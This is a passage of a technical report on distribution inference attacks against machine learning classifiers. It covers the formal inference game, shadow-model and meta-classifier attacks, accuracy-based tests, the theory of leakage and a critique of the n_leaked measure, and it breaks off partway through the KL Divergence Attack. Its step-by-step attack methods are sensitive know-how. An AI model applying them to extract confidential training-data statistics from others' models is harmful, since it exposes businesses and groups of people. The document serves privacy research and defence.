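# Black-Box Distribution Inference by Comparing a Model's Predictions with Shadow Models

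## What distribution inference is and how it was done before

Distribution inference is an attack on a trained machine learning model in which an adversary infers a statistical fact about the population behind the training data, such as the share of women among a bank's customers. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that sells surfboards and other sports goods and trains a recommender system on its customers' data, including their ages. A competitor wants to know whether the shop sells to many young people or few. The competitor never sees a customer record but can query the recommender. Surfboards are more popular with young people than with old people, so a recommender trained on mostly young customers will behave a little differently from one trained on mostly older customers, and that difference can reveal which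 group the shop mostly sells to.

*Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a company that trains a spam filter on its internal email and shares the filter. An outsider might use the filter to infer what share of the company's email is negative in tone, and a rise in that share near the end of a financial quarter could mean that the company is performing below expectations. An auditor could also use distribution inference to check whether a training set under-represents some group.

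Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign an input to one of several classes. A classifier usually returns a probability for each class, and the list of these probabilities for one input is called a prediction vector. The victim model is the model under attack. An adversary with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. Label-only access is a narrower form in which the output is just the predicted class. An adversary with white-box access can also see the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the KL Divergence Attack, a black-box method that compares the victim's predictions with those of models the adversary trains locally. It built on a formal definition from 2021 and on attacks going back to 2013.

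### One record or the whole distribution

In membership inference, the better-known attack on training data, the adversary tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of how researchers define such attacks, give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease. Showing that a person's record was in the training set reveals that the person was infected. In distribution inference, the adversary instead tries to learn about the distribution the trainer sampled from, whichever records the trainer drew. Suri and Evans (2021) based their definition on this difference in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*.

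The terminology is inconsistent. Older papers call distribution inference "property inference", and some call it "attribute inference", which more often means guessing a missing field in one person's record. *QuanText* (2026) still treats "property inference" and "distribution inference" as synonyms.

A defense against one attack may not protect against the other. Differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee for personal data, limits how much any single record can affect what a model reveals. The proportion of women in a set of 50,000 records barely depends on any one record, so a model can satisfy the guarantee and still reveal that proportion.

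Researchers disagree about whether distribution inference harms anyone. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference carries no significant privacy risk, because it reveals a general property of a data set and nothing specific to a target person. The paper makes an exception for federated learning, in which many devices jointly train one model and a single phone's training data may all describe its owner. The argument is mostly right about individuals, but the shop in the surfboard case still loses a business secret. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues first described the attack in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013). They wanted to learn what made one vendor's classifier better than another's, and wrote that they were not interested in privacy leaks.

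The two attacks also overlap in one case. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) considers an adversary who wants to know whether a certain person contributed to a database of cancer patients. The adversary has only a rough idea of the person's weight and blood pressure, which amounts to a distribution over possible records. The adversary must then distinguish a training distribution with this person's data mixed in from one without it. This is formally distribution inference, but a correct answer reveals the person's diagnosis. The paper calls it distributional membership inference.

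### The inference game

Any useful model has learned something about the population its data came from, so the line between ordinary learning and an attack is not obvious. Suri and Evans therefore defined the attack as a game of the kind cryptographers use to define security, modelled on an earlier game for membership inference. The game starts with a common distribution D, such as emails labelled for spam. Two functions, G₀ and G₁, each turn D into a candidate distribution. Both players know D, G₀ and G₁. The game runs as follows.

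1. The trainer flips a fair coin to choose a secret bit b, which is 0 or 1.
2. The trainer draws a training set S from the candidate distribution G_b(D).
3. The trainer fits a model M to S.
4. The adversary gets access to M, black-box or white-box depending on the variant.
5. The adversary applies some procedure H to M and announces a guess, b̂.

The adversary wins only by finding out which candidate the trainer used. Anything M reveals about email in general does not count as a leak, because D is public.

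In the email example, G₀ might produce a distribution in which 80% of messages have a negative tone, and G₁ one in which 50% do. The share of records with the property is the property ratio, α, so here α₀ = 0.8 and α₁ = 0.5. If D₊ stands for the records that have the property and D₋ for those that lack it, each candidate is a mixture of the two:

α · D₊ + (1 − α) · D₋

The candidate distributions in the game don't have to differ by a ratio, though. Suri and Evans also used scientific citation networks that differed in their average number of links per paper, a property that no single record has.

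They measure success by the adversary's advantage. Spelled out for the guess "1", it is

Adv = | Pr[b̂ = 1 when b = 1] − Pr[b̂ = 1 when b = 0] |

An adversary who answers "1" for 80% of the models that came from G₁(D) and for 30% of those that came from G₀(D) has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An adversary who ignores the model and guesses answers "1" equally often in both cases, so their advantage is zero.

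Because the coin is fair, advantage can be calculated from accuracy and vice versa. The adversary in the example is right 80% of the time in one case and 70% in the other, so 75% overall, and 2 × 0.75 − 1 is again 0.5. Salem and colleagues give the general formula for advantage, (p − G) / (1 − G), where p is the adversary's success rate and G is the success rate of someone with no access to the model. If the coin were biased so that trainers chose G₀ nine times out of ten, an adversary could be right 90% of the time by always answering "0", and the formula would correctly put the advantage at zero.

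The adversary knows the common distribution and both candidates. In experiments, this knowledge takes the form of a data sample that shares no records with the trainer's. The adversary can use it to build training sets of either kind and train shadow models, which are stand-ins for the victim whose training distribution is known. The adversary does not have the victim's training data or any information on how the trainer collected it. Suri and Evans defend this setup by arguing that the adversary needs only hypotheses worth testing and can choose G₀ and G₁ accordingly. Naidu calls it the standard assumption in the literature and uses the same game in 2026.

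It is still a strong assumption. The surfboard competitor would need customer data that resembles the shop's and includes ages, as well as two specific proportions of young customers to choose between. If the candidates are 20% and 50% and the true proportion is 35%, neither is correct, but an attack designed to choose between them will still output one.

Suri and Evans list as one limit of their definition that the game covers only two candidates at a time and does not directly describe an adversary who wants to estimate α itself, although they went on to run such attacks. Hartmann and colleagues later widened the definition. In their version, the trainer draws an index r from any set R of possible distributions, finite or infinite, and the adversary's guess r̂ is scored by its distance from r. The advantage is the expected improvement over the best blind guess. For a ratio equally likely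 to take any value between 0 and 1, the best blind guess is 0.5, which is off by 0.25 on average, so an adversary whose estimates are off by 0.05 on average has an advantage of 0.20. Experiments still usually used two candidates, partly because it is easy to interpret how often the adversary was right.

### Attacks that read the parameters

The first attacks assumed white-box access. Ateniese and colleagues reasoned that training changes a classifier's internal structure, so a second classifier, which they called a meta-classifier, might learn to recognise the changes that a given property leaves behind. The adversary assembles many training sets, some with the property and some without, and trains a shadow classifier on each. The adversary then writes each shadow classifier's parameters as rows of numbers, labels the rows by whether its training set had the property, and trains the meta-classifier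 on them. Finally, the adversary runs the meta-classifier on the victim's parameters to predict whether the victim's training set had the property.

They tried this on a speech recogniser built from hidden Markov models, the usual technique for speech at the time, using 11,137 recordings from the open VoxForge collection. The property was whether all the training speakers had an Indian English accent, which was not recorded as a feature. The meta-classifier, a decision tree, correctly labelled 922 of 1,016 test rows. When they kept only the five speech sounds whose parameters differed most between accents, precision on the Indian class rose from 0.75 to 0.95. In a second experiment, they trained 70 classifiers to separate web traffic from domain-name lookups. For half of the classifiers, the web traffic in the training data went only to Google's search engine, and for the other half, none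 of it did. The meta-classifier's precision on the Google class was 0.95.

These numbers established that the leak exists but are a poor measure of its size. Each row represented one speech sound or one support vector (a training record kept as part of the classifier), so the scores count parts of models rather than whole models. The training sets were also strongly biased by design, all one accent or all one website, and the paper acknowledges that such classifiers are unlikely to end up in a commercial product.

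Neural networks posed an added difficulty because the neurons within a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their connections, changes the network's list of parameters but not the function it computes. A meta-classifier that reads the raw list therefore has to learn that an enormous number of different lists represent the same function. To address this, Ganju (2018), in the master's thesis *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, compared three approaches and found that treating each layer as a set worked better than sorting the neurons into a standard order or treating the network as a graph.

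*Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018) made the set-based method the standard white-box attack. Its meta-classifier is a permutation-invariant network (PIN). For each layer, the PIN applies a learned function to every neuron's weights separately and adds up the results, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter. Each layer's sum feeds into the processing of the next layer, and the PIN predicts the training distribution from the sums of all the layers. The attack took a lot of computation because it used 800 shadow models per candidate distribution, and it needed full access to the victim's parameters. It handled only fully connected layers until Suri and Evans extended it to the convolutional layers common in image models.

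Suri and Evans also gave a reason to doubt some of the early success. On US census data, Ganju and colleagues had reported 97% accuracy in telling models trained on 38% women from models trained on 65% women. Suri and Evans closely reproduced this result under the original conditions, in which the adversary's and the victim's data overlapped and changing the ratio could also change the training set's size or label balance. When they separated the data and held size and label balance fixed, accuracy fell to 62%. It stayed close to 100% on an easier comparison, between a training set with no white people and one that was 87% white. In the first comparison, then, the PIN had mostly detected differences other than the share of women. A high score on the inference game is weak evidence that an attack can infer a property unless the two candidates differ only in that property.

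### Attacks that read only the outputs

Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020), in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, moved the meta-classifier to the black-box setting, in an attack that later papers call ZTO after their surnames. They considered several banks that pool their records to train a detector of suspicious transactions. Cryptography hides each bank's data from the others during training, but every bank may query the finished model. One bank could use those queries to learn, say, whether another has more female customers than male, which would be useful for a marketing campaign.

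A single prediction reveals almost nothing about a whole data set, so ZTO combines many. The adversary sends the same k query records to every model. A model with l classes returns a vector of l probabilities for each query, and the adversary concatenates these into one vector of k × l numbers. For example, 1,000 queries to a four-class model give 4,000 numbers. The adversary collects such a vector from every shadow model, half of them trained on data with the property and half on data without it, and trains a meta-classifier on the labelled vectors. This classifier can be as simple as logistic regression. The adversary then sends the same queries to the victim model and applies the meta-classifier to the resulting vector to predict whether the victim's training data had the property.

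This takes about 100 shadow models, up to 1,000 queries and no access to the model's parameters, which is far less than a PIN needs. The adversary does need full prediction vectors and auxiliary data distributed like the victim's. Zhang and colleagues used the attack to infer whether the other party's data split 33:67 or 67:33 on some attribute, and it was right between 61% and 98% of the time, depending on the data set. Deleting the sensitive attribute before training lowered the range only slightly, to between 59% and 96%, because other columns such as occupation and working hours are correlated with it. To distinguish more than two candidate splits, the adversary can train shadow models at each one, such as 10:90, 50:50 and 90:10, and use the meta-classifier to choose among them.

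A meta-classifier of this kind has to learn from only about a hundred examples, each containing thousands of numbers. Suri and Evans asked how well an adversary could do with much simpler methods, and proposed two tests that use only the victim model's accuracy.

The Loss Test requires no shadow models whatsoever. The adversary draws a test set S₀ from G₀(D) and another, S₁, from G₁(D), submits both to the victim and checks how many labels it gets right. A model should do better on data that resemble its training data, so the adversary names the candidate with the higher accuracy:

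b̂ = 1 if acc(M, S₀) < acc(M, S₁), and b̂ = 0 otherwise

Here acc(M, S) is the accuracy of model M on the set S. Label-only access is enough if the adversary knows the true labels of the test records. If the model's loss (the error measure that training minimises) is available, the adversary can use it instead of accuracy, with the inequality reversed. The test gets its name from this use of loss.

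The Loss Test may fail when one candidate distribution is easier to classify than the other. Suppose that income is easier to predict for women than for men, and that G₁(D) contains more women. A model trained on G₀(D) might then score 84% on S₀ and 87% on S₁, while a model trained on G₁(D) scores 83% and 88%. Each model slightly outperforms the other on data from its own distribution, as the test assumes. But both score higher on S₁, so the adversary always answers "1" and is right half the time. Suri and Evans saw this sort of failure in both of the census comparisons taken from Ganju and colleagues, where the Loss Test did no better than random guessing.

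The Threshold Test corrects for difficulty by calibrating on shadow models, 50 per candidate in their experiments. First the adversary finds out which test set separates the two families better. For each set S_c, with c equal to 0 or 1, they compute

γ_c = (sum of acc(Mᵢ, S_c) over shadow models from G₀(D)) − (sum of acc(Mᵢ, S_c) over shadow models from G₁(D))

and keep the set for which γ_c is larger in absolute value. Call it S_k. Next they search for the cut-off λ that best divides the shadow models by their accuracy on S_k. If γ_k is positive, models from G₀(D) tend to score higher on this set, and λ is the value of Λ that maximises

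δ(Λ) = (number of G₀ models with acc(Mᵢ, S_k) ≥ Λ) + (number of G₁ models with acc(Mᵢ, S_k) < Λ)

The adversary then measures the victim's accuracy on S_k and answers "0" if it is at least λ and "1" otherwise. If γ_k is negative, the two answers are swapped. In the invented income example, the two families' accuracies differ by one percentage point on both sets. On S₀ the cut-off would lie between 83% and 84%, so the adversary would correctly classify a victim with 84% accuracy as a G₀ model.

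On the census data, the Threshold Test worked much better than the Loss Test. In the comparison of 38% with 65% women, it matched the PIN's accuracy of just under 63%, using 50 shadow models per candidate instead of the PIN's 800. Neither figure is impressive, though, for the harder question of a small shift in the ratio. Calibration also has a weakness. The Loss Test compares the victim with itself on two data sets, so it is not affected if the victim is slightly better or worse on both. The Threshold Test compares the victim with a fixed threshold set using other models, so a one-point gap between families is easily lost if models of the same family vary by two points. Suri and Evans (2021) reported in *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks*, a shorter early version of the work, that the Threshold Test did consistently worse than the Loss Test on X-ray images of hands.

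Both tests failed on the citation network, even though the PIN-style meta-classifier could distinguish training graphs whose average number of links per paper differed by just one. The victim's parameters therefore held information that accuracy did not reveal. Accuracy can miss such information because it reduces a model's behaviour on a whole test set to one number. Two models can each get 85% of the records right but make their mistakes on different people and with different degrees of confidence, and neither test would distinguish them.

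None of these adversaries interferes with training. Chase and colleagues studied a stronger adversary that adds doctored records to the training data beforehand. With about 10% of the data poisoned, it exceeded 90% accuracy using label-only queries.

By 2022, an adversary without access to the victim model's parameters could either train a meta-classifier on its raw prediction vectors or use only its accuracy. In most settings, both approaches performed much worse than the white-box attack. The KL Divergence Attack uses full prediction vectors, as ZTO does, but compares them directly with those of the shadow models, so it doesn't need a meta-classifier.

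## Theory: why a model's predictions reveal its training distribution, and how the leak is measured

If the label Y is 0 or 1 and X is the input features, a classifier's ideal output for an input x is the average label of all records with those features, E[Y|X = x]. A black-box adversary sees only the model's estimates of this average, so the training distribution can leak only by changing those estimates. Hartmann and colleagues identified three sources of such changes: the two candidate distributions may differ in E[Y|X], the model's assumptions may not fit the data, and the training set is finite.

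They argue that this list of the causes of leakage is complete. If E[Y|X] is the same under both candidate distributions, a model that has learned it perfectly gives the same outputs whichever one it was trained on. In that case, any leak must come from the model's errors, which occur because its assumptions are wrong or because it was trained on too little data.

### When the candidates differ in E[Y|X]

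Suppose that the sports shop's model predicts how likely a customer is to buy a surfboard, with the month as an input, and that a competitor wants to know where the customers live. People buy surfboards in summer, which falls in different months in the two hemispheres. Suppose for illustration that northern customers buy with a probability of 6% in July and 2% in January, and southern customers with a probability of 2% in July and 6% in January. If 80% of the customers live in the north, the correct prediction for July is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2%. If only 20% do, it is 2.8%. A single query about July can therefore distinguish the two cases, most clearly when the model is perfect. The same query would not distinguish them if the model returned only a label, because the label would be "no purchase" in both cases.

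Hartmann and colleagues' formal proof uses linear regression, in which the label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The usual least-squares estimates of the weights are correct on average. If the true weights differ between the candidate distributions, the average estimates differ too, and an adversary can do better than guessing.

The surfboard example works because the hemisphere is not an input to the model. If it were, the model would predict 6% for northern customers in July and 2% for southern ones, whatever the mix. The same holds for any property T that is itself a feature, as long as the candidates differ only in how often T occurs. When T is latent, meaning that the model does not receive it as an input, the model has to average over both groups:

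E[Y | X = x] = Σₜ E[Y | X = x, T = t] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

The weights Pr(T = t | X = x) depend on the property ratio α, so the prediction does too, unless both groups have the same average label at x.

Some experimental results fit this distinction. In US census data, sex is an input to the model, so only the model's errors can leak the share of women. In X-ray images of hands, sex is latent. When Suri and Evans trained white-box meta-classifiers to estimate the share directly, the mean squared error was 0.053 on the census data and 0.001 on the X-rays. But sex is also latent in their celebrity photographs, where the error was 0.030. A face usually shows a person's sex, and if X nearly determines T, the property behaves almost like a feature. That may explain part of the gap. Suri and Evans wrote that they did not yet understand why the X-ray models leaked so much more.

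### When only the model's errors leak

Now suppose the competitor wants to know the customers' ages, and age is an input. Only imperfections in the model can reveal the answer.

A model's inductive bias is the set of assumptions built into its architecture and training. Hartmann and colleagues take a case where the true rule is Y = X + 1 plus noise, but the trainer fits a line through the origin, Y = βX. Least squares then sets β to the average of x·y divided by the average of x². Let the feature take the values 1 and 2 equally often under G₀(D), and 2 and 4 under G₁(D). Without noise, the results are:

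- Under G₀(D), β = 4 / 2.5 = 1.6, so the model predicts 3.2 for x = 2.
- Under G₁(D), β = 13 / 10 = 1.3, so the model predicts 2.6 for x = 2.

The correct answer is 3 in both cases. Each line makes a compromise that suits its own training data, and the compromise reveals which data it was. More records do not help, because each β converges to its own wrong value. (The difference vanishes if the feature is symmetric around zero, an exception that the paper overlooks.)

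Finite data can leak even when the model's form is correct. In a regression with one feature, the estimated slope varies from one training set to another with variance

σ² / (n · s²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of records and s² the variance of the feature. Take σ = 1 and n = 100, and let the feature have a standard deviation of 1 under G₀(D) and 2 under G₁(D). The estimated slope then has a standard deviation of 0.1 under G₀(D) and 0.05 under G₁(D). It misses the true slope by 0.2 or more about once in 22 training sets under G₀(D), but only about once in 16,000 under G₁(D). A large miss is therefore strong evidence for G₀(D).

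Hartmann and colleagues point out that both variances shrink to zero as n grows, and recommend more training data as a remedy. In this example, though, one standard deviation stays twice the other at every n. An adversary who knew the true slope and could read the estimate to enough decimal places would guess correctly about 66% of the time, however large the training set. In practice, rounding and the randomness of training would probably hide such a small difference.

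### The synthetic experiments and the reach of the linear proofs

Hartmann and colleagues then tested each source on neural networks, using synthetic data to isolate one source at a time. Each record had four normally distributed features, and a randomly generated network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons computed its label. The victim models had the same architecture as the labelling network. For each experiment, they trained 1,024 victims and ran two meta-classifier attacks. One attack used the victim's weights, and the other used its outputs on 1,024 random queries. Each attack had 2,048 shadow models.

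Researchers made E[Y|X] differ by copying the labelling network and adding random noise to every weight of the copy. Both attacks became more accurate as the noise grew. The researchers then held the noise fixed and stopped the training at different levels of error. Victim models that fitted the data better leaked more.

The experiment on wrong inductive bias used a single labelling network and shifted the average of the features, and the adversary had to estimate the size of the shift. Early stopping now simulated wrong inductive bias, and the relationship reversed. The worse the victim fitted the data, the better the adversary's estimates were, except that this trend reversed slightly for the white-box attack on the worst-fitted victims. In the third experiment, enlarging the training set from 512 to 2,048 records made the estimates worse. When the adversary only had to choose between the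 two extreme shifts, the task was so easy that fit made no visible difference.

Early stopping is only a rough substitute for a wrong model, because a half-trained network of the right architecture could still learn the correct function, whereas a line through the origin never can. The finite-data experiment also differs from its linear counterpart in that its labels contained no noise. With σ = 0, the variance formula predicts no leak, so the leak must have arisen in some other way, perhaps from how the networks interpolate between training points.

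Naidu calls linear regression a strong assumption and notes that the extension to neural networks is empirical. Still, one example is enough to show that a source can leak, and a simple one is best. A defence that promises worst-case protection therefore has to deal with all three sources. But the proofs do not predict how much a real network will leak, and results from small networks with four inputs are weak evidence about image classifiers.

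In theory, a better fit increases the leak from differences in E[Y|X] and usually reduces the leak from errors, so whether a better model leaks more depends on which effect is larger. On real data, Suri and colleagues found a positive correlation, above 0.55, between a model's accuracy at its own task and the leakage. In smile detectors trained on celebrity photographs, leakage was already high after one pass through the data and fell once the models began to overfit. Both findings suggest that differences in E[Y|X] matter a good deal in practice. However, leakage could also have fallen because an overfitted victim no longer resembles the adversary's shadow models.

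### Measuring the leak in records

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of leakage, because 95% is a far greater achievement for ratios of 0.5 and 0.51 than for 0.5 and 0.9. Suri and Evans therefore convert accuracy into a number of records. They imagine an adversary who receives n records drawn from the training distribution instead of a model, and who applies the best possible statistical test to them. Write α_lo for the smaller of the two ratios and α_hi for the larger, and let

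r = max( α_lo / α_hi , (1 − α_hi) / (1 − α_lo) )

The closer the ratios, the closer r is to 1. Their Lemma 4.1 states that this adversary's accuracy is at most

½ + ½ · √(1 − rⁿ)

The proof has five steps.

1. If both candidates are equally likely, the best test has an accuracy of ½ + ½ · TV. Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.
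2. A record with the property is α_hi / α_lo times as likely under the high-ratio candidate as under the other, and no record favours that candidate more strongly. In the opposite direction, the limit is (1 − α_lo) / (1 − α_hi).
3. The KL divergence from one distribution to another is the average logarithm of this likelihood ratio, over records from the first distribution. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the largest ratio. The smaller of the two limits is −log r.
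4. For n independent records, the divergences add up, to at most −n · log r.
5. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), turns this into TV ≤ √(1 − rⁿ). Substituting into step 1 gives the lemma.

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, explains the advantage of the inequality in step 5 over the better-known Pinsker's inequality, which bounds TV by √(KL/2). Because TV is never more than 1, Pinsker's bound is uninformative when the KL divergence exceeds 2.

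Theorem 4.2 runs the lemma backwards. Let ω be the accuracy of an attack on a model. Setting the bound equal to ω gives rⁿ = 1 − (2ω − 1)² = 4ω(1 − ω), and therefore

n_leaked = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log r

For an accuracy of 95%, the numerator is log 0.19 = −1.661. With ratios of 0.5 and 0.51, r is 0.5/0.51 = 0.980 and its logarithm is −0.0198, so n_leaked is about 84. With ratios of 0.5 and 0.9, r is 0.556 and its logarithm is −0.588, so n_leaked is about 3. For graphs, Suri and Evans derive a similar formula by assuming that the number of links per node follows Zipf's law, which makes nodes with more links proportionally rarer.

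There is also a version for adversaries who estimate α itself. If an adversary draws N records and uses the share with the property as the estimate, the expected squared error is α(1 − α)/N. For an attack with squared error ω, Theorem 4.3 therefore sets

n_leaked = α(1 − α) / ω

An attack that misses a true ratio of 0.5 by 0.05 has a squared error of 0.0025, which corresponds to 100 records.

This version can mislead badly because it compares the attack with one particular estimator, not with the best possible one. On race in the census data, Suri and Evans report an average n_leaked of 6.0, although the attack's mean squared error was 0.091, compared with 0.1 for always guessing 0.5. Always guessing 0.5 gives a higher average n_leaked, 7.9, without using any model. That average covers true ratios from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, excluding 0.5, where the value is infinite. At a true ratio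 of 0.4, for example, the guess has a squared error of 0.01, so its n_leaked is 0.24/0.01 = 24.

### Testing the yardstick

For two candidate distributions, n_leaked is only a lower bound on the number of records an adversary would need to match the attack's accuracy, because Theorem 4.2 inverts an upper bound on accuracy. An adversary with exactly that many records may be far less accurate than the attack. Suri and Evans nonetheless describe n_leaked as equivalent to drawing that many records and running an optimal test, and Suri and colleagues repeat the description.

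The calculation below, which is original to this report, gives the exact number of records an optimal test needs. Only whether a record has the property helps to tell the candidates apart, so the adversary can reduce n records to the number k that have it. This count follows a binomial distribution. The best test is to choose the candidate under which k is more likely.

Take an attack from *Dissecting Distribution Inference* that distinguished census models trained on 50% women from models trained on 20% women with 89.8% accuracy. Here r is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and n_leaked is log 0.366 / log 0.625 = 2.1. An adversary who draws two records faces these probabilities:

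| Women among two records | Probability if α = 0.5 | Probability if α = 0.2 | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The adversary is right with probability 0.75 if the true ratio is 0.5 and 0.64 if it is 0.2. The average is 69.5%, which is 20 points below the attack's accuracy. The best test reaches 89.4% with 15 records and 90.7% with 16, so it needs 16 records to match the attack.

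Two steps of the proof cause the gap. Step 3 replaces the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the true divergence (0.193 here), with the logarithm's largest value (0.470). Using the true divergence would raise n_leaked from 2.1 to 5.2. The rest of the gap comes from the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality in step 5.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the ratios. The same calculation for other pairs, with a normal approximation in the last row, gives:

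| Candidate ratios | Accuracy | n_leaked | Records an optimal test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 95% | 2.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 95% | 2.8 | 12 |
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 89.8% | 2.1 | 16 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 95% | 84 | about 27,000 |

The understatement is largest when the two ratios are close. Canonne shows that the number of tosses needed to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability ½ + ε grows as 1/ε². For small ε, however, log r is about −2ε, so n_leaked grows only as 1/ε. Halving ε therefore doubles n_leaked but quadruples the number of records needed.

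This undermines the main purpose of n_leaked, which is to compare attacks across different pairs of ratios. Suri and colleagues write that it measures the attacker's capabilities independently of α₀ and α₁. But in the table, the attack on 0.5 and 0.2 has a lower n_leaked than the attack on 0.5 and 1.0, even though matching the first takes four times as many records as matching the second.

It also changes how to read low n_leaked values. Suri and Evans concluded that most of their attacks were less accurate than the best test on two random records. For ratios of 0.5 and 0.2, their formula equates an n_leaked of 2 with 89.0% accuracy, so an attack with 80% accuracy would fall below 2 even though it beats the best test on two records by more than ten percentage points. In the census comparison of 38% with 65% women, the Threshold Test's accuracy was just under 63%. They called this barely better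 than guessing and reported an n_leaked of 0.03, though their own formula gives 0.12. The best test on a single record would be 63.5% accurate, so the attack was weak but revealed nearly as much as one record would.

Statisticians already have a measure that behaves better. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, explain that when both candidates are equally likely, the number of records needed for an error rate δ is, up to a constant factor, log(1/δ) / h². Here h² is the Hellinger divergence, which for two property ratios is

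h² = 1 − √(α₀α₁) − √((1 − α₀)(1 − α₁))

For the four pairs in the table, this formula gives about 10, 28, 44 and 60,000 records. These are all between 2.2 and 2.8 times the exact binomial count, so comparisons between pairs of ratios remain roughly right. The exact count is also easy to compute, so researchers could report it instead.

The exact count also limits attacks, because a model cannot reveal more about its training distribution than its training records do. If a trainer draws 3,600 records at random, no attack can distinguish a proportion of 0.5 from one of 0.51 with more than about 73% accuracy, even with full access to the data. Reaching 95% would require at least 27,000 records. Lemma 4.1 gives a much looser limit, allowing practically 100% accuracy with 3,600 records.

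n_leaked still has its uses. As a lower bound it is valid: an attack with an n_leaked of 20 has extracted at least as much as 20 records would reveal about the choice between the two candidates. For a fixed pair of ratios, it also ranks attacks in the same order as accuracy and spreads out the results near 100%, where differences in accuracy look small. Going from 95% to 99% nearly doubles it. The same stretching makes averages over several pairs hard to interpret, because one almost perfect result can outweigh many poor ones, and at 100% accuracy the value is infinite. Accuracy for a stated pair of ratios is the safer number to compare.

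## The attack step by step

### The source of the idea

Suri and colleagues took the idea for their attack from research on memorisation. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) asked whether an image classifier can memorise a detail that appears in only one of its training images, in *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*. Their motivating example was a hospital that removes patients' names from X-ray films before training a model but misses one. They wanted a test that needs only the model's outputs, so that someone who knows the name but cannot see the training data could check whether the model has memorised it.

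The tester takes a set of unrelated images and makes three versions of each: a clean one, one with the suspected detail pasted in, and one with a random patch of the same size. The tester then submits all of them to the model and uses KL divergence to measure how far each addition moves the prediction from the one for the clean image. The score is a difference between two averages:

score = (average shift from the suspected detail) − (average shift from a random patch)

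A score above zero counts as evidence of memorisation. In one experiment, the researchers stamped a five-pixel-wide letter A in the corner of a single training image from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The letter shifted the trained model's predictions by 0.058 on average and random patches shifted them by 0.028, so the score was 0.030.

A positive score is more informative than a negative one. On handwritten digits, eight of 15 models trained with the letter scored above zero, and none of the 15 trained without it did. The test therefore detects that a model has memorised a feature, rather than that a record was in the training set. Suri and colleagues blur this distinction a little when they describe the two cases as "instance present or not".

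Hartley and Tsaftaris call their problem an extreme form of property inference, in which, for example, only one person in the training set wears glasses. Their memorisation test compares one model's predictions on different versions of an input, takes the difference between two average divergences, and sets the threshold at zero. The KL Divergence Attack, which infers ordinary property ratios, uses the same difference and threshold but compares different models' predictions on the same input. The adversary therefore has to train shadow models, which the memorisation test doesn't require.

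The attack also needs more than one shadow model per candidate, because chance affects what any single model learns. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) found in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* that memorisation varied considerably with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

### Preparing the shadow models and the probes

Suri and colleagues split each data set between the victim and the adversary so that the adversary would have data the victim's trainer did not use. The victim's part was at least twice the size of the adversary's for the hand X-rays and the citation network, three times for the celebrity photographs and a set of Texas hospital records, and four times for the census data.

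Each side then samples from its own part to reach the property ratio it wants. For a ratio of 0.2 women, it samples one woman for every four men. In the citation network, the researchers removed papers, recounting the links as they went, until the average number of links per paper reached the target.

The adversary trains shadow models on each candidate, normally 50 per candidate. M₀¹, M₀², and so on are trained on data from G₀(D), and M₁¹, M₁², and so on are trained on data from G₁(D). The shadow models learn the same task as the victim, so if the victim predicts income, they also predict income, not the share of women. In the standard version of the attack, they also have the same architecture as the victim.

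Next the adversary assembles the probe data X, drawing half of the records from G₀(D) and half from G₁(D). If the candidates have 50% and 20% women, about 35% of the probes will be women. The adversary does not need the correct labels of the probes, because the attack only compares predictions with other predictions. This is an advantage over the Loss Test and the Threshold Test, though the adversary still needs labelled data to train the shadow models.

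Finally, the adversary submits every probe to the victim and all the shadow models and stores the prediction vectors. Because the probes are the same, any difference between two models' predictions comes from the models themselves.

### The three equations

The first equation measures how far apart two models' predictions are. For models N and M,

E[KL(N‖M)] = average over x in X of Σ_c N(x)_c · log( N(x)_c / M(x)_c )  (1)

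Here x is a probe, c runs over the classes, and N(x)_c is the probability that model N gives to class c on x. E is the expectation, taken as an average over the probes. In the attack, N is always a shadow model and M is the victim. The base of the logarithm does not matter, since changing it multiplies every divergence by the same number. The figures below use natural logarithms.

Suppose that for one probe the shadow model gives two classes the probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, and the victim gives them 0.70 and 0.30. The divergence is

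0.60 · log(0.60/0.70) + 0.40 · log(0.40/0.30) = −0.0925 + 0.1151 = 0.0226

Individual terms can be negative, as the first one is here, but the total cannot. It is zero only if the two prediction vectors are identical. It has no upper limit, because the victim's probability is in the denominator and can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The order of the two models matters because the first model's probabilities are the weights. With the victim first, the same two predictions have a divergence of 0.0216.

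The second equation compares the victim with two shadow models at once, N from G₀(D) and P from G₁(D):

λ(M, N, P) = E[KL(N‖M)] − E[KL(P‖M)]  (2)

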